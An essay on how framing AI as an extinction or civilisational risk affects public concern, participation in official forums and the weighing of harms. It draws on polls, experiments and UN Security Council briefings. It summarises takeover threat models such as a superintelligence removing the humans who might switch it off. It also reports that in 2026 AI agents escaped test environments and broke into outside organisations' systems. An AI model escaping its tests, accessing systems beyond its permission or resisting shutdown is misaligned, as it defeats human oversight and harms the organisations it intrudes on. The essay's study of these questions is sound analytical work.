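# Treating AI as a Civilisation-Scale Issue: Effects on Participation, Institutions and the Weighing of Harms

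## What it means to treat AI as a civilisation-scale issue

Since 2023 many scientists, company heads and governments have described advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a danger to humanity or to civilisation as a whole. Some mean human extinction. Others mean that people might slowly lose control of their economies and governments to machines, or that a small group might use AI to hold power permanently. Critics reply that AI already harms people, through biased decisions, fraud and lost work, and that these harms deserve attention first. Whoever is right about the danger, describing AI this way may itself affect what the public fears, whom governments consult, which institutions take charge, and how people weigh a distant, permanent loss against an injury today.

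Communication scholars would call this description a frame, a selective way of presenting an issue. Robert Entman's *Framing* (1993) lists four functions of frames: defining a problem, naming its cause, passing a moral judgement and proposing a remedy. In his example, American journalists using the "cold war" frame presented a foreign civil war as the problem, communist rebels as its cause, their aggression as godless, and American support for the other side as the remedy. One sentence can perform several of these functions, and a frame need not perform all four.

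Selecting some facts means leaving out others, and Entman illustrated the effect with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that threatened to kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain; the other had a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The certain rescue was chosen by 72 per cent. When the researchers described the same options by deaths (400 people die for certain, or a gamble between no deaths and 600), only 22 per cent chose the certain option. Each subject saw only one wording, though, while people who follow the news about AI usually see competing ones. Entman also warned that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced readers, because they bring their own beliefs.

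### One sentence from 2023

The best-known statement of the extinction warning is the Statement on AI Risk, published on 30 May 2023. In its single sentence, the signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and they compared the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies building the most advanced systems. Leaders from Meta had not signed.

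Entman's four functions fit the sentence unevenly. The problem is extinction, and no other harm from AI appears. The cause is "AI", with no reference to any company, investor or government, even though the heads of three AI companies signed. A sentence about the risk "from firms racing to build AI" would have blamed the firms instead, and would probably have drawn fewer signatures. For the judgement, the signatories placed AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, which ranked its importance without blaming anybody. The remedy, "mitigating", is compatible with more research, with regulation or with a complete halt, and only the word "global" narrows the choice.

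David Krueger, an AI researcher then at the University of Cambridge, had proposed making the statement a single sentence rather than a longer letter so that more people could agree on it. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, added detail in the press release. He called for institutions and for international cooperation of the kind that had reduced the danger of nuclear war, and he named misuse and misinformation as immediate risks that also needed attention.

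### Extinction and other permanent losses

Extinction is one kind of existential risk. *Existential Risks*, a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Bostrom classed even a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years as an "endurable" risk, horrible as it would be, because humanity could eventually recover.

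In *The precipice*, Toby Ord (2020) defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's potential, and an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy it. He distinguished three forms: humanity could die out, civilisation could collapse beyond recovery, or civilisation could survive intact but locked into a terrible form with little or no value. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves explains why extinction alone would make a poor definition. Humanity will die out some day anyway, if only because the universe will run down, so what matters is whether it dies out too early.

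Existential risk here has Bostrom's meaning of a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future possibilities. The civilisational frame is the broader presentation of AI as something that could change or end the course of human civilisation. A ten-year AI-run dictatorship would fit this frame but not Bostrom's definition. So would a culture in which machines write most of the songs and supply most of the companionship, even if nobody dies and many people like it.

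*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how civilisation might change without a massacre, or any machine plotting against people. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of American GDP, and labour has received around 60 per cent of GDP for over a century. If AI did most work better and more cheaply than people can, wages would shrink, and households would lose the buying power that lets them influence what is produced. A government that lived on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to heed its citizens. Companies that had grown rich by replacing workers could spend their money on shaping law and opinion, which would make it easier to replace more workers.

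In the milder version, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps through a basic income or shares in companies, while their part in economic decisions shrinks towards nothing. Kulveit and colleagues count this as an enormous loss of human potential even if living standards never fall, but a person who places little value on self-government for its own sake might call the same future a success. The same process can also favour a few people over the rest, if a small group owns the systems and no longer needs anyone else's labour or consent.

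### Present harms and two roads to catastrophe

A near-term harm, by contrast, is one that AI already does or is about to do to identifiable people, such as discrimination, fraud, job loss or harm to children. Researchers have usually separated such harms from existential risk by scope and severity. Extinction would affect everyone and could not be reversed, unlike a biased hiring system, which harms some people and can be repaired. Hinton made this distinction in a 2023 CNN interview, when he contrasted his own worries with those of Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias, whose concerns he did not regard as "existentially serious".

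The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh thinks the line hides a connection. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive catastrophe, which comes from one overwhelming event, from accumulative catastrophe, which comes from many smaller harms that add up. Her example of the first is Bostrom's paperclip thought experiment, in which somebody gives a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. Whatever its goal, the system does better at it if nobody switches it off and if it controls more material. It therefore removes the humans who might switch it off and uses their bodies as raw material, without malice.

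Her example of the second is a story set in 2040. Faked video and personalised propaganda have made public argument nearly impossible. Criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. (The figure is part of the story, not a forecast.) Each problem weakens society's ability to absorb the next, until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse. On this account, near-term harms could combine to cause an existential catastrophe, so someone who reduces fraud or surveillance now may also reduce existential risk.

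In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026) makes the sociological objection that people fight back. He criticises Kasirzadeh, as well as Kulveit and colleagues, for including only feedback that makes matters worse. Societies in these scenarios slide towards disaster without strikes, movements or governments that reverse course. Much of this criticism is sound. In Kasirzadeh's account of surveillance, citizens resist, but this only provokes more surveillance. Jedlička is less fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who ask directly whether people would notice and coordinate to stop the process. They answer "not necessarily", because the economic pressure would also affect the governments and the culture through which people would have to organise. Neither side has measured whether that pressure would overcome political resistance.

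### From an open letter to a call for prohibition

Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener warned about intelligent machines in the middle of the twentieth century, long before the present debate. The modern series of public letters began in January 2015, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter on research into "robust and beneficial" AI. Stephen Hawking and many AI researchers signed it. They wrote that AI could bring great benefits but that there were pitfalls to avoid, and they asked mainly for research.

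In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the same institute published a second letter. The signatories asked laboratories to pause training the most powerful systems for at least six months, and wrote of losing control of civilisation. The one-sentence Statement followed in May. Its organisers thought experts found it hard to speak about the worst risks, according to the preamble reported in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). In a launch post, *Statement on AI Extinction*, they hoped to move the subject further into the "Overton window", the range of views people can voice publicly without seeming absurd. So the organisers had their own theory of framing, that a short, respectable sentence would make a subject discussable. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared the sentence and wrote that his government was looking at it very carefully.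 In November, Britain held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park.

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a further statement, which described the problem more broadly than the 2023 statement and proposed a specific remedy. According to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, the signatories listed economic upheaval, loss of human control and threats to civil liberties as well as extinction. They called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Under the wording in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the prohibition could be lifted only when scientists broadly agree that developers can build such a system safely and keep it under control, and when the public firmly supports the step. The one-sentence statement of 2023 had not mentioned giving the public a say. The Future of Life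 Institute later counted almost 65,000 signatures, including those of Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Scholars had meanwhile been shifting their attention from sudden takeover to slower kinds of loss, and by August 2026 Jedlička was criticising the slower scenarios as well.

### Who holds which view

Five positions recur in the debate.

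- Existential-risk advocates, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, hold that superintelligence will probably destroy humanity unless governments halt or strictly control its development.
- Accelerationists, such as the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, hold that technology is the source of human progress and that slowing AI down does harm.
- Critics who start from present injustice, such as Gebru and her Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), hold that the urgent dangers are surveillance, exploited labour and racial bias, and that these follow from who has power.
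- National-security strategists, such as the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, hold that the country that leads in advanced AI will gain a decisive advantage over its rivals.
- Those who regard AI as a normal technology, such as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expect it to spread slowly enough for existing institutions to adapt.

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared the first three by reading one manifesto-style text from a prominent holder of each view. For existential risk they chose MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), because MIRI is the largest and most established organisation of its kind. For accelerationism, which has few formal organisations, they chose Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), and for the critics DAIR's *Research Philosophy* (2022). They examined what future each text presents, who wins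 and loses, what part science plays, and how much room people have to change course.

The answers differ most over who should act. MIRI wants an internationally coordinated "off switch" for the development of superintelligence. Andreessen trusts markets and "builders", and treats regulators as obstacles. DAIR's researchers want the communities that a technology affects to help design it, to be paid for that work and to be free to refuse the technology altogether. Optimists as well as pessimists treat AI as a civilisation-scale issue. Andreessen does so as much as MIRI, imagining abundance and perhaps a future among the stars.

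Oldenburg and Papyshev also found that all three texts present the future as settled, for good or ill, unless people soon adopt the writer's remedy. This finding deserves some caution because manifestos exist to call for action, so a researcher who selects them will find urgency. The study also uses only one text per camp, and DAIR's is older than the other two, so it cannot be a response to either. Oldenburg and Papyshev call their study a snapshot and favour a "pragmatic" approach of their own, based on observed results and continuous monitoring.

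Other methods divide the debate differently. For *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) combined computer analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts with 57 interviews of AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. They found three ongoing arguments rather than fixed camps: how people build AI, whether an AI system is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to slow development down or speed it up. The five positions above mostly concern the third argument.

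### Four possible effects

None of these studies shows that a frame changed what anyone did, and Oldenburg and Papyshev say they do not know how the ideas reach policymakers. Such an effect is still worth looking for. Jedlička cites the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it is failing and withdraw their money. Expectations about AI, correct or not, could likewise alter events before the expected technology exists.

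First, warnings of extinction from prominent people may make the public more likely to notice the danger, remember it and fear it. Second, treating AI as a threat to the whole species may affect who participates in decisions about it. Officials who see the threat as technical may turn to the few people who understand the most advanced systems, and hear less from workers or people harmed by an algorithm. But the scale of the threat is also a reason to consult the whole public, as the signatories of 2025 did.

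The third effect is on institutions. Comparison with nuclear war may lead governments to give responsibility for AI to the bodies that deal with war, and to accept exceptional measures in the name of survival, a process that scholars of international relations call securitisation. The last effect is on how harms are weighed. A permanent loss that affects every future generation can seem to outweigh almost any present harm, even if it is unlikely. Many critics fear that attention to such losses reduces attention to present harms (the distraction hypothesis).

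All four claims face the same alternative explanation. AI systems became far more capable and common while the warnings spread, so people might have worried, governments might have created new offices, and experts might have gained influence regardless of how anyone described AI.

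## What warnings of extinction do to public concern

People can believe that AI may destroy humanity without ranking it among their top political issues. The Argument's *NEW POLL* (2026) surveyed 3,008 registered American voters between 29 May and 3 June. It found that 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of all voters surveyed, left AI out of their top two.

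Believing that a risk is real, ranking it above other problems and acting on it are separate outcomes, and a warning may change one without changing the others. For example, a warning may make readers more worried even if hardly any of them write to a politician.

### What people say they believe

The share of people who believe in the danger of extinction depends heavily on the question. In September 2026, 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A Politico survey from the same month is the source of the figure in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) breaks that figure down into 17 per cent who thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent who saw a significant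 risk and 26 per cent who saw a moderate one. The 63 per cent therefore includes both people who think that outcome nearly certain and anyone for whom "moderate" means one chance in fifty.

Questions about concern are also ambiguous. Two people who both put the chance of extinction at 2 per cent may answer differently, one "very concerned" because the outcome would be so terrible and the other "not concerned" because it is so unlikely. David Moss, who wrote Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, objects to such questions because they mix how people feel about a risk with how likely they think it is. (The "CAIS statement" is the Center for AI Safety's Statement on AI Risk.) When Rethink Priorities asked Americans for a probability instead, the median answer was 15 per cent, and 13 per cent of respondents answered zero.

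Agreeing with the Statement means accepting both that AI poses a risk of extinction and that this risk should be a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey, 59 per cent of Americans agreed with it and 26 per cent disagreed. To find out why people disagreed, the researchers put the Statement to 1,101 new respondents and sorted the written explanations of the 342 who rejected it. The most common objection, from 36 per cent, was that other problems mattered more. Many of these people disliked the comparison with nuclear war in particular, and others named climate change. Some 23.4 per cent denied that AI would cause extinction, and 21.6 per cent thought AI was not a threat yet, including one respondent who said Apple's Siri could not reliably take down text messages. Fewer than 3 per cent dismissed the idea as science fiction.

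Much of the opposition was therefore about how AI ranks against other priorities, and some objectors thought AI dangerous in other ways. The comparison with nuclear war may have made the Statement implausible to part of the public even as it made it respectable to officials, though nobody in this study read a version without it. Moss also warns that people's stated reasons may be rationalisations. The younger half of the objectors cited other priorities much more often than the older half (43.3 against 27.8 per cent), but he found this while exploring the data and wants a larger study to confirm it.

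### Three experiments with headlines

To learn whether a warning changes belief, researchers need to choose at random who reads it. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three such experiments with 10,800 participants in total, and preregistered their hypotheses before collecting the data. They mainly tested the distraction hypothesis as it applies to ordinary readers, rather than to legislators or funders.

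Participants were recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research studies, and the samples were balanced by gender and political views. One group read five headlines, each with its opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about AI's immediate dangers, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not influence the answers.

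In Study 1 (February 2024), 3,000 Americans rated what the researchers called capability, meaning how likely they thought AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, a given problem. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that this question mixed how probable an outcome was with how bad it would be. So in Study 2 (May), they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons separately about likelihood over the next ten years and about impact, or how significant an outcome would be if it occurred. In Study 3 (June), they asked 4,800 Americans all three questions.

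The headlines did change belief, though modestly. On a five-point scale, people who had read about existential risk rated AI's capability of causing it 0.28 points higher in Study 1 and 0.25 points higher in Study 3. On a ten-point version of the same question in Study 3, the rise of 0.31 points was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and at the usual 5 per cent threshold three or four of them would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

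Ratings of immediate harms mostly rose after people read about extinction, the opposite of what distraction would produce. In Study 1, people rated AI's capacity to cause immediate harms 0.18 points higher out of five. The same rating rose by 0.12 points in Study 3, but that increase was not significant after the correction. Ratings of how likely immediate harms were rose by 0.36 points out of ten in Study 2, which was also not significant after the correction, and hardly changed in Study 3.

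In Study 2, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale. The adjusted P value was 0.051, just above the 0.05 threshold for significance, which is only a convention. The fall was also larger than the 0.31-point rise in perceived existential capability, which was measured on a scale of the same length. Study 2 alone would give fair grounds to suspect that the headlines distracted people somewhat from immediate harms.

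Study 3 did not replicate the fall of 0.42 points. Its estimate was a rise of 0.11 points, with an unadjusted P value of 0.45, which implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4. A fall of 0.42 is well outside that range. But Study 3 was not an exact replication, because it had no British participants and each person rated every statement instead of one random statement from each category. The average of the two estimates is a fall of about 0.15 points out of ten, which would hardly matter even if it were real. On this evidence, Hoes and Gilardi are right to conclude that they found no consistent distraction, though their title slightly overstates their results.

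Such ratings can reveal only so much, because people can rate every harm as a serious concern. A reader may give both extinction and fraud nine out of ten, but a voter with one vote has to choose. Hoes and Gilardi also collected rankings and asked people about signing a petition, but the main text of their article reports results only for the three ratings. In Study 3, participants in every group thought immediate harms much more likely than existential ones. They rated the impact of both kinds about equally, which is odd if taken literally. Perhaps a ten-point scale leaves too little room to rate extinction above other serious harms.

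### An evening at Harvard

A longer argument might affect concern more than five headlines, which take a minute or two to read. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard University for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models learn from human writing and may therefore understand human values better than earlier systems would have. Audience questions took another 13 minutes. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared attendees' anonymous answers from immediately before and after the event. About 180 people attended, and the researchers could match the two sets of answers for 89 of them.

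Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but this exaggerates the change because people chose among seven bands, so the median could only jump from the middle of one band (40 to 60 per cent) to the middle of the next. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 89 people, 54 stayed in the same band, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

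Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Those who had heard a great deal raised theirs by 3 points on average. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to engage with the counterarguments, but this is a guess based on two people.

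The audience was unusual even before Soares spoke, with 93 per cent of the matched attendees agreeing with the Statement on AI Risk, compared with 70 per cent of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. AI researchers who answered a similar question about probability in 2023 gave a median of 5 per cent, though their question did not assume that nobody would interfere with the companies. People who attend a talk with that title are mostly curious or already worried, and those who found it unconvincing may have left without filling in the second survey. Some may have felt pressure to agree with Soares, who was still in the room and was one of the two researchers. The study had no comparison audience and no later survey. The result is good evidence that an hour of argument can raise concern among newcomers who chose to come, though an equally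 able sceptic might have lowered it again the following week.

### From concern to action

Campaigners care more about what people will do than about the ratings they give in surveys. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, looked for the messages that would make Americans most likely to take a step such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. They tested 18 messages on 1,063 people in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

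The survey used best-worst scaling, which pollsters also call MaxDiff. Each respondent saw four random messages, picked the most and the least compelling, and did this 15 times, so that every message came up about three times per person. A message's score rises when people pick it as most compelling and falls when they pick it as least compelling, so a score of zero means that the two roughly cancel. The advantage of this method is that someone who would give every message eight out of ten on an ordinary scale has to choose between them, for example between a message about jobs and one about extinction.

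Of the six themes, jobs scored highest, children second and existential risk lowest. Trippenbach and colleagues call existential risk the weakest theme across all demographic groups, but in their results it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Best-worst scores are relative, however. If any of the 18 messages would send every resident of one town to a politician's office, and none would move anyone in another town to act, the two towns would still produce identical scores if their residents ranked the messages in the same order. Last place for existential risk therefore shows that people found the other messages more compelling, but it does not show that warnings of extinction leave them unmoved. The survey also did not require anyone to sign or write anything. Because each theme had only three messages, the wording of one could affect the theme's average. A single sentence about an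 AI therapist lowered the average for the mental health theme, which would otherwise have been about zero.

Trippenbach and colleagues work at the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, organisations that campaign or advise on how to communicate about AI and its governance. They accept that AI could cause extinction and want more public pressure for regulation, so they had no motive to play down the danger. But they have a professional stake in the conclusion that campaigns need different messages, and their paper is partly an argument for the strategy they recommend.

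The researchers offer three psychological explanations for the low score: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage more easily with things that affect their own lives. Evidence from other fields supports all three, but the researchers concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of them applies to AI.

Search data gives the argument some further support. Worldwide Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Statement appeared, but from a very low base, and the Bletchley Park summit that November made little difference. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, and his family's account of his conversations with a chatbot. Trippenbach and colleagues sensibly treat these figures as illustrative, since few frightened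 people would type the exact words "AI extinction", and searching for a topic takes much less commitment than writing to a legislator.

The winning theme, jobs, does not lead straight to action either. People in the focus groups cared deeply about jobs, but they seldom connected the danger to their own job with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

People may support regulation without fearing extinction. *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), by the message-testing firm Engagious, reported that respondents backed six AI policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The firm had also tried to persuade people to worry about catastrophe by citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Company heads may be poor messengers, since 74 per cent of Americans in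 the September Quinnipiac University Poll had little or no trust in them.

### Five years of polls

Experiments and message tests measure responses over minutes, but the warnings have gone on for years. The longest consistent survey series is in Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026), which reports the percentage of American adults who feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life.

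| Year | All adults | Republicans and leaners | Democrats and leaners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 45 | 31 |
| 2022 | 38 | 45 | 31 |
| 2023 | 52 | 59 | 46 |
| 2024 | 51 | 55 | 46 |
| 2025 | 50 | 50 | 51 |
| 2026 | 52 | 49 | 56 |

The only large rise in the total came between 2022 and 2023, when other measures also jumped. According to New Humanist, the share of Britons who named AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction rose from 7 to 17 per cent in those years. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that the proportion of elected local officials who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35 per cent in the spring of 2022 to 55 per cent in May and June 2023.

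The open letters of 2023 came too soon after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 for a yearly poll to separate the effects of the two on public concern. Millions of people had tried ChatGPT or read about it before most of them heard any signatory speak. Hatz and colleagues say they cannot rule out other influences in the period.

Scientists and company heads kept issuing warnings for three years after 2023, but overall public concern hardly changed. This is harder to reconcile with the idea that each new warning adds to public fear. Over the same period, the parties changed places in how concerned they were. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows the same pattern on extinction itself. Between 2023 and September 2026, concern rose from 42 to 61 per cent among liberals and stayed at about 45 per cent among conservatives. Everybody could hear the warnings,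 so they do not by themselves explain why concern rose only among liberals. Part of the explanation may be that people take cues on divisive subjects from their own side's politicians, a tendency that Hatz and colleagues mention from earlier research.

Worry about jobs grew as well. The share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 64 per cent in 2024 to 71 per cent in 2026 in Pew Research Center surveys, and from 73 to 79 per cent in a single year according to Gallup (2026). In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), it rose from 56 per cent in April 2025 to 70 per cent the following March. These increases would be unexpected if talk of extinction were displacing more immediate worries, though those worries might have grown even faster without it.

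Despite this growth in concern, AI is not near the top of the public's list of problems. In June 2025 survey data from Trippenbach and colleagues, respondents in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland (about 2,000 in each country) considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment.

### After the summer of 2026

Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, expected public opinion to move quickly once the danger stopped being theoretical. He compared AI with abortion in the United States, where polls had not shown how strongly voters would react to the end of *Roe v. Wade* until the Supreme Court overturned it. His prediction was partly tested in the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke out of company tests and into the computers of outside organisations, and in September, when current and former employees of Anthropic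 warned that AI could kill everyone.

Several September polls suggest that the public is worried about AI. In an Economist/YouGov survey of 18 to 21 September, 53 per cent of Democrats, 45 per cent of Independents and 29 per cent of Republicans thought the risks of AI were very serious. YouGov's headline was *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The Politico survey found that 48 per cent favoured pausing the development of more advanced models and 31 per cent favoured continuing it.

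To attribute a change in concern to the summer, though, one needs results for the same question from shortly before it. The Pew Research Center survey took place in June and The Argument's ended on 3 June, so both were too early to show a change over the summer. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* gives a YouGov figure of 36 per cent for concern that AI will end the human race, but that figure is from late 2024, nearly two years before. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* has a more recent figure of 41 per cent, from March 2026, but the question was about "a technology" ending the human race. That figure should not be compared with the 73 per cent in September's Quinnipiac University Poll, because the wording and the pollster both changed.

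Quinnipiac repeated one question, on whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September 53 per cent expected more harm, which the pollsters described as little changed from March. This is the cleanest comparison available, and it shows almost no effect. But the question was about daily life, which break-ins at technology companies had not affected for most people, so concern about survival could have risen without changing the answers.

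The incidents do not seem to have made autonomous machines the main fear, either. In the same poll, 52 per cent of Americans were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent were more worried about AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found the same order in a mid-September survey of 2,051 adults. Most worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, and even more worried about people misusing it. Very few wanted to stop AI completely.

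### One more warning

Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to read headlines, so they can say with some confidence, as a poll could not, that the headlines caused the change they measured. But by February 2024 their participants, including the control group who read no headlines that day, had already lived through a year of news about AI and extinction and decades of films about murderous robots. The experiment therefore measured the effect of one more warning. A small effect might mean that warnings do little, or that earlier warnings had already had most of their effect.

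The participants also answered immediately after reading, so the shift may have faded within days, or it may have grown if they talked to friends or heard the claim again from someone they trusted. Outside the study, people hear rebuttals too, and many would never have clicked on the headline.

Warnings of extinction could also distract the public by crowding out other news, which these experiments don't test. An editor who gives the front page to extinction may drop a story about a welfare algorithm that wrongly cut off people's payments. Readers then worry less about the algorithm because they never heard of it. In the experiment, the existential headlines didn't displace any other story, since the control group read no headlines. To detect displacement, researchers would have to study what editors print as well as how readers respond.

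Interviewing the same people repeatedly would help with some of these problems. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) covers 1,241 Americans who were interviewed in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. With such a panel, researchers can see who changed their minds and ask what those people had read or heard in between. The fieldwork ended on 19 July, before most of the summer's news, so another round of interviews could show whose views changed after that news.

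## Who is heard in official forums

A government that believes AI could end humanity has to decide whom to consult about it. There are good reasons to expect that this belief will narrow participation, and also that it will widen it.

The range of people heard would narrow because officials would expect the danger to come from the most advanced systems, which few people outside the companies that build them have examined closely. The companies keep many details secret, partly to protect them from competitors and partly to stop criminals from using them. Officials would therefore turn to company heads, a few scientists and the security services. They would not invite a union organiser who knows exactly how warehouse software sets the pace of work, because that knowledge does not help them judge whether a future model will escape its developers' control.

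Treating AI as a civilisation-scale issue could widen participation because everyone has an interest in staying alive, whether or not they have technical knowledge. A nurse has as much to lose from extinction as a chief executive, and political opponents who disagree about taxes can agree about survival. Officials who take the danger seriously therefore have a reason to consult everybody, and campaigners can recruit people who would never otherwise sign the same letter.

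Both could happen at once in different places, since a meeting has limited seats and an open letter can take any number of signatures.

### Four meetings of the Security Council

The members of the UN Security Council preside in turn for a month each, and the president can choose a subject for a special meeting. According to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025), Britain used its turn in July 2023 to hold the Council's first formal meeting on AI, and the United States convened the second in December 2024. South Korea and France followed. The following people from outside governments and the UN briefed the four meetings.

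| Meeting | Convener | Outside briefers |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Britain | Jack Clark (Anthropic), Zeng Yi (Chinese Academy of Sciences) |
| December 2024 | United States | Yann LeCun (Meta), Fei-Fei Li (Stanford University) |
| September 2025 | South Korea | Yoshua Bengio (University of Montreal), Yejin Choi (Stanford University) |
| September 2026 | France | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Clément Delangue (Hugging Face), Yoshua Bengio |

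People who worked for AI companies gave at least five of these ten briefings, and university or institute researchers gave the rest. No trade unionists or representatives of people harmed by algorithms briefed the Council.

The company share was highest in 2026, at three out of four. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the 2026 meeting was also the Council's first to focus specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The narrowing argument predicts this pattern, but recent incidents could also explain the guest list. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its own models reached outsiders' systems during tests. The Council therefore had reason to hear from these companies whatever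 it thought about the future of AI. Four meetings are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

The earlier meetings fit the narrowing argument less well. LeCun, who briefed the Council in 2024, was then Meta's chief AI scientist and one of the best-known critics of extinction warnings. The following year, Choi spoke partly about the concentration of AI among a few companies and countries. Mishra's *AI must not decide humanity's fate, UN chief warns Security Council* quotes her as saying that this leaves others "waiting at the door". She also told the Council that leading models perform worse in many languages other than English.

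António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, briefed the first three meetings and raised subjects that company heads might have left out. In his 2024 remarks (*Secretary-General Tells Security Council That 'AI' Must Never Equal 'Advancing Inequality'*), he mentioned border surveillance, predictive policing and AI's energy use. So the Council heard about near-term harms from an official, but not from the people who had suffered them.

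Two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot, were invited to make statements to the UN Security Council in 2026, according to a source cited in The Straits Times' *DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI this week, sources say*. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) later named executives only from OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. The heads of China's leading developers have rarely said in public that AI might evade human control. American executives already talk about this risk, so a meeting on it suits them better, which may narrow participation even when the organisers invite others.

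### What the briefers of 2026 wanted, and the answers

Amodei, who spoke by video link, made the most specific proposals. He called for agreements that ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better ways to verify the results, and an international system for reporting serious incidents (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026). He also promised that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to make each new system safe. Anthropic had been asking for some of these measures for years. In 2023, Clark told the Council that companies could not be trusted to guarantee safety and urged work on testing for dangerous capabilities and flaws (Lederer, *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can't be trusted*, 2023).

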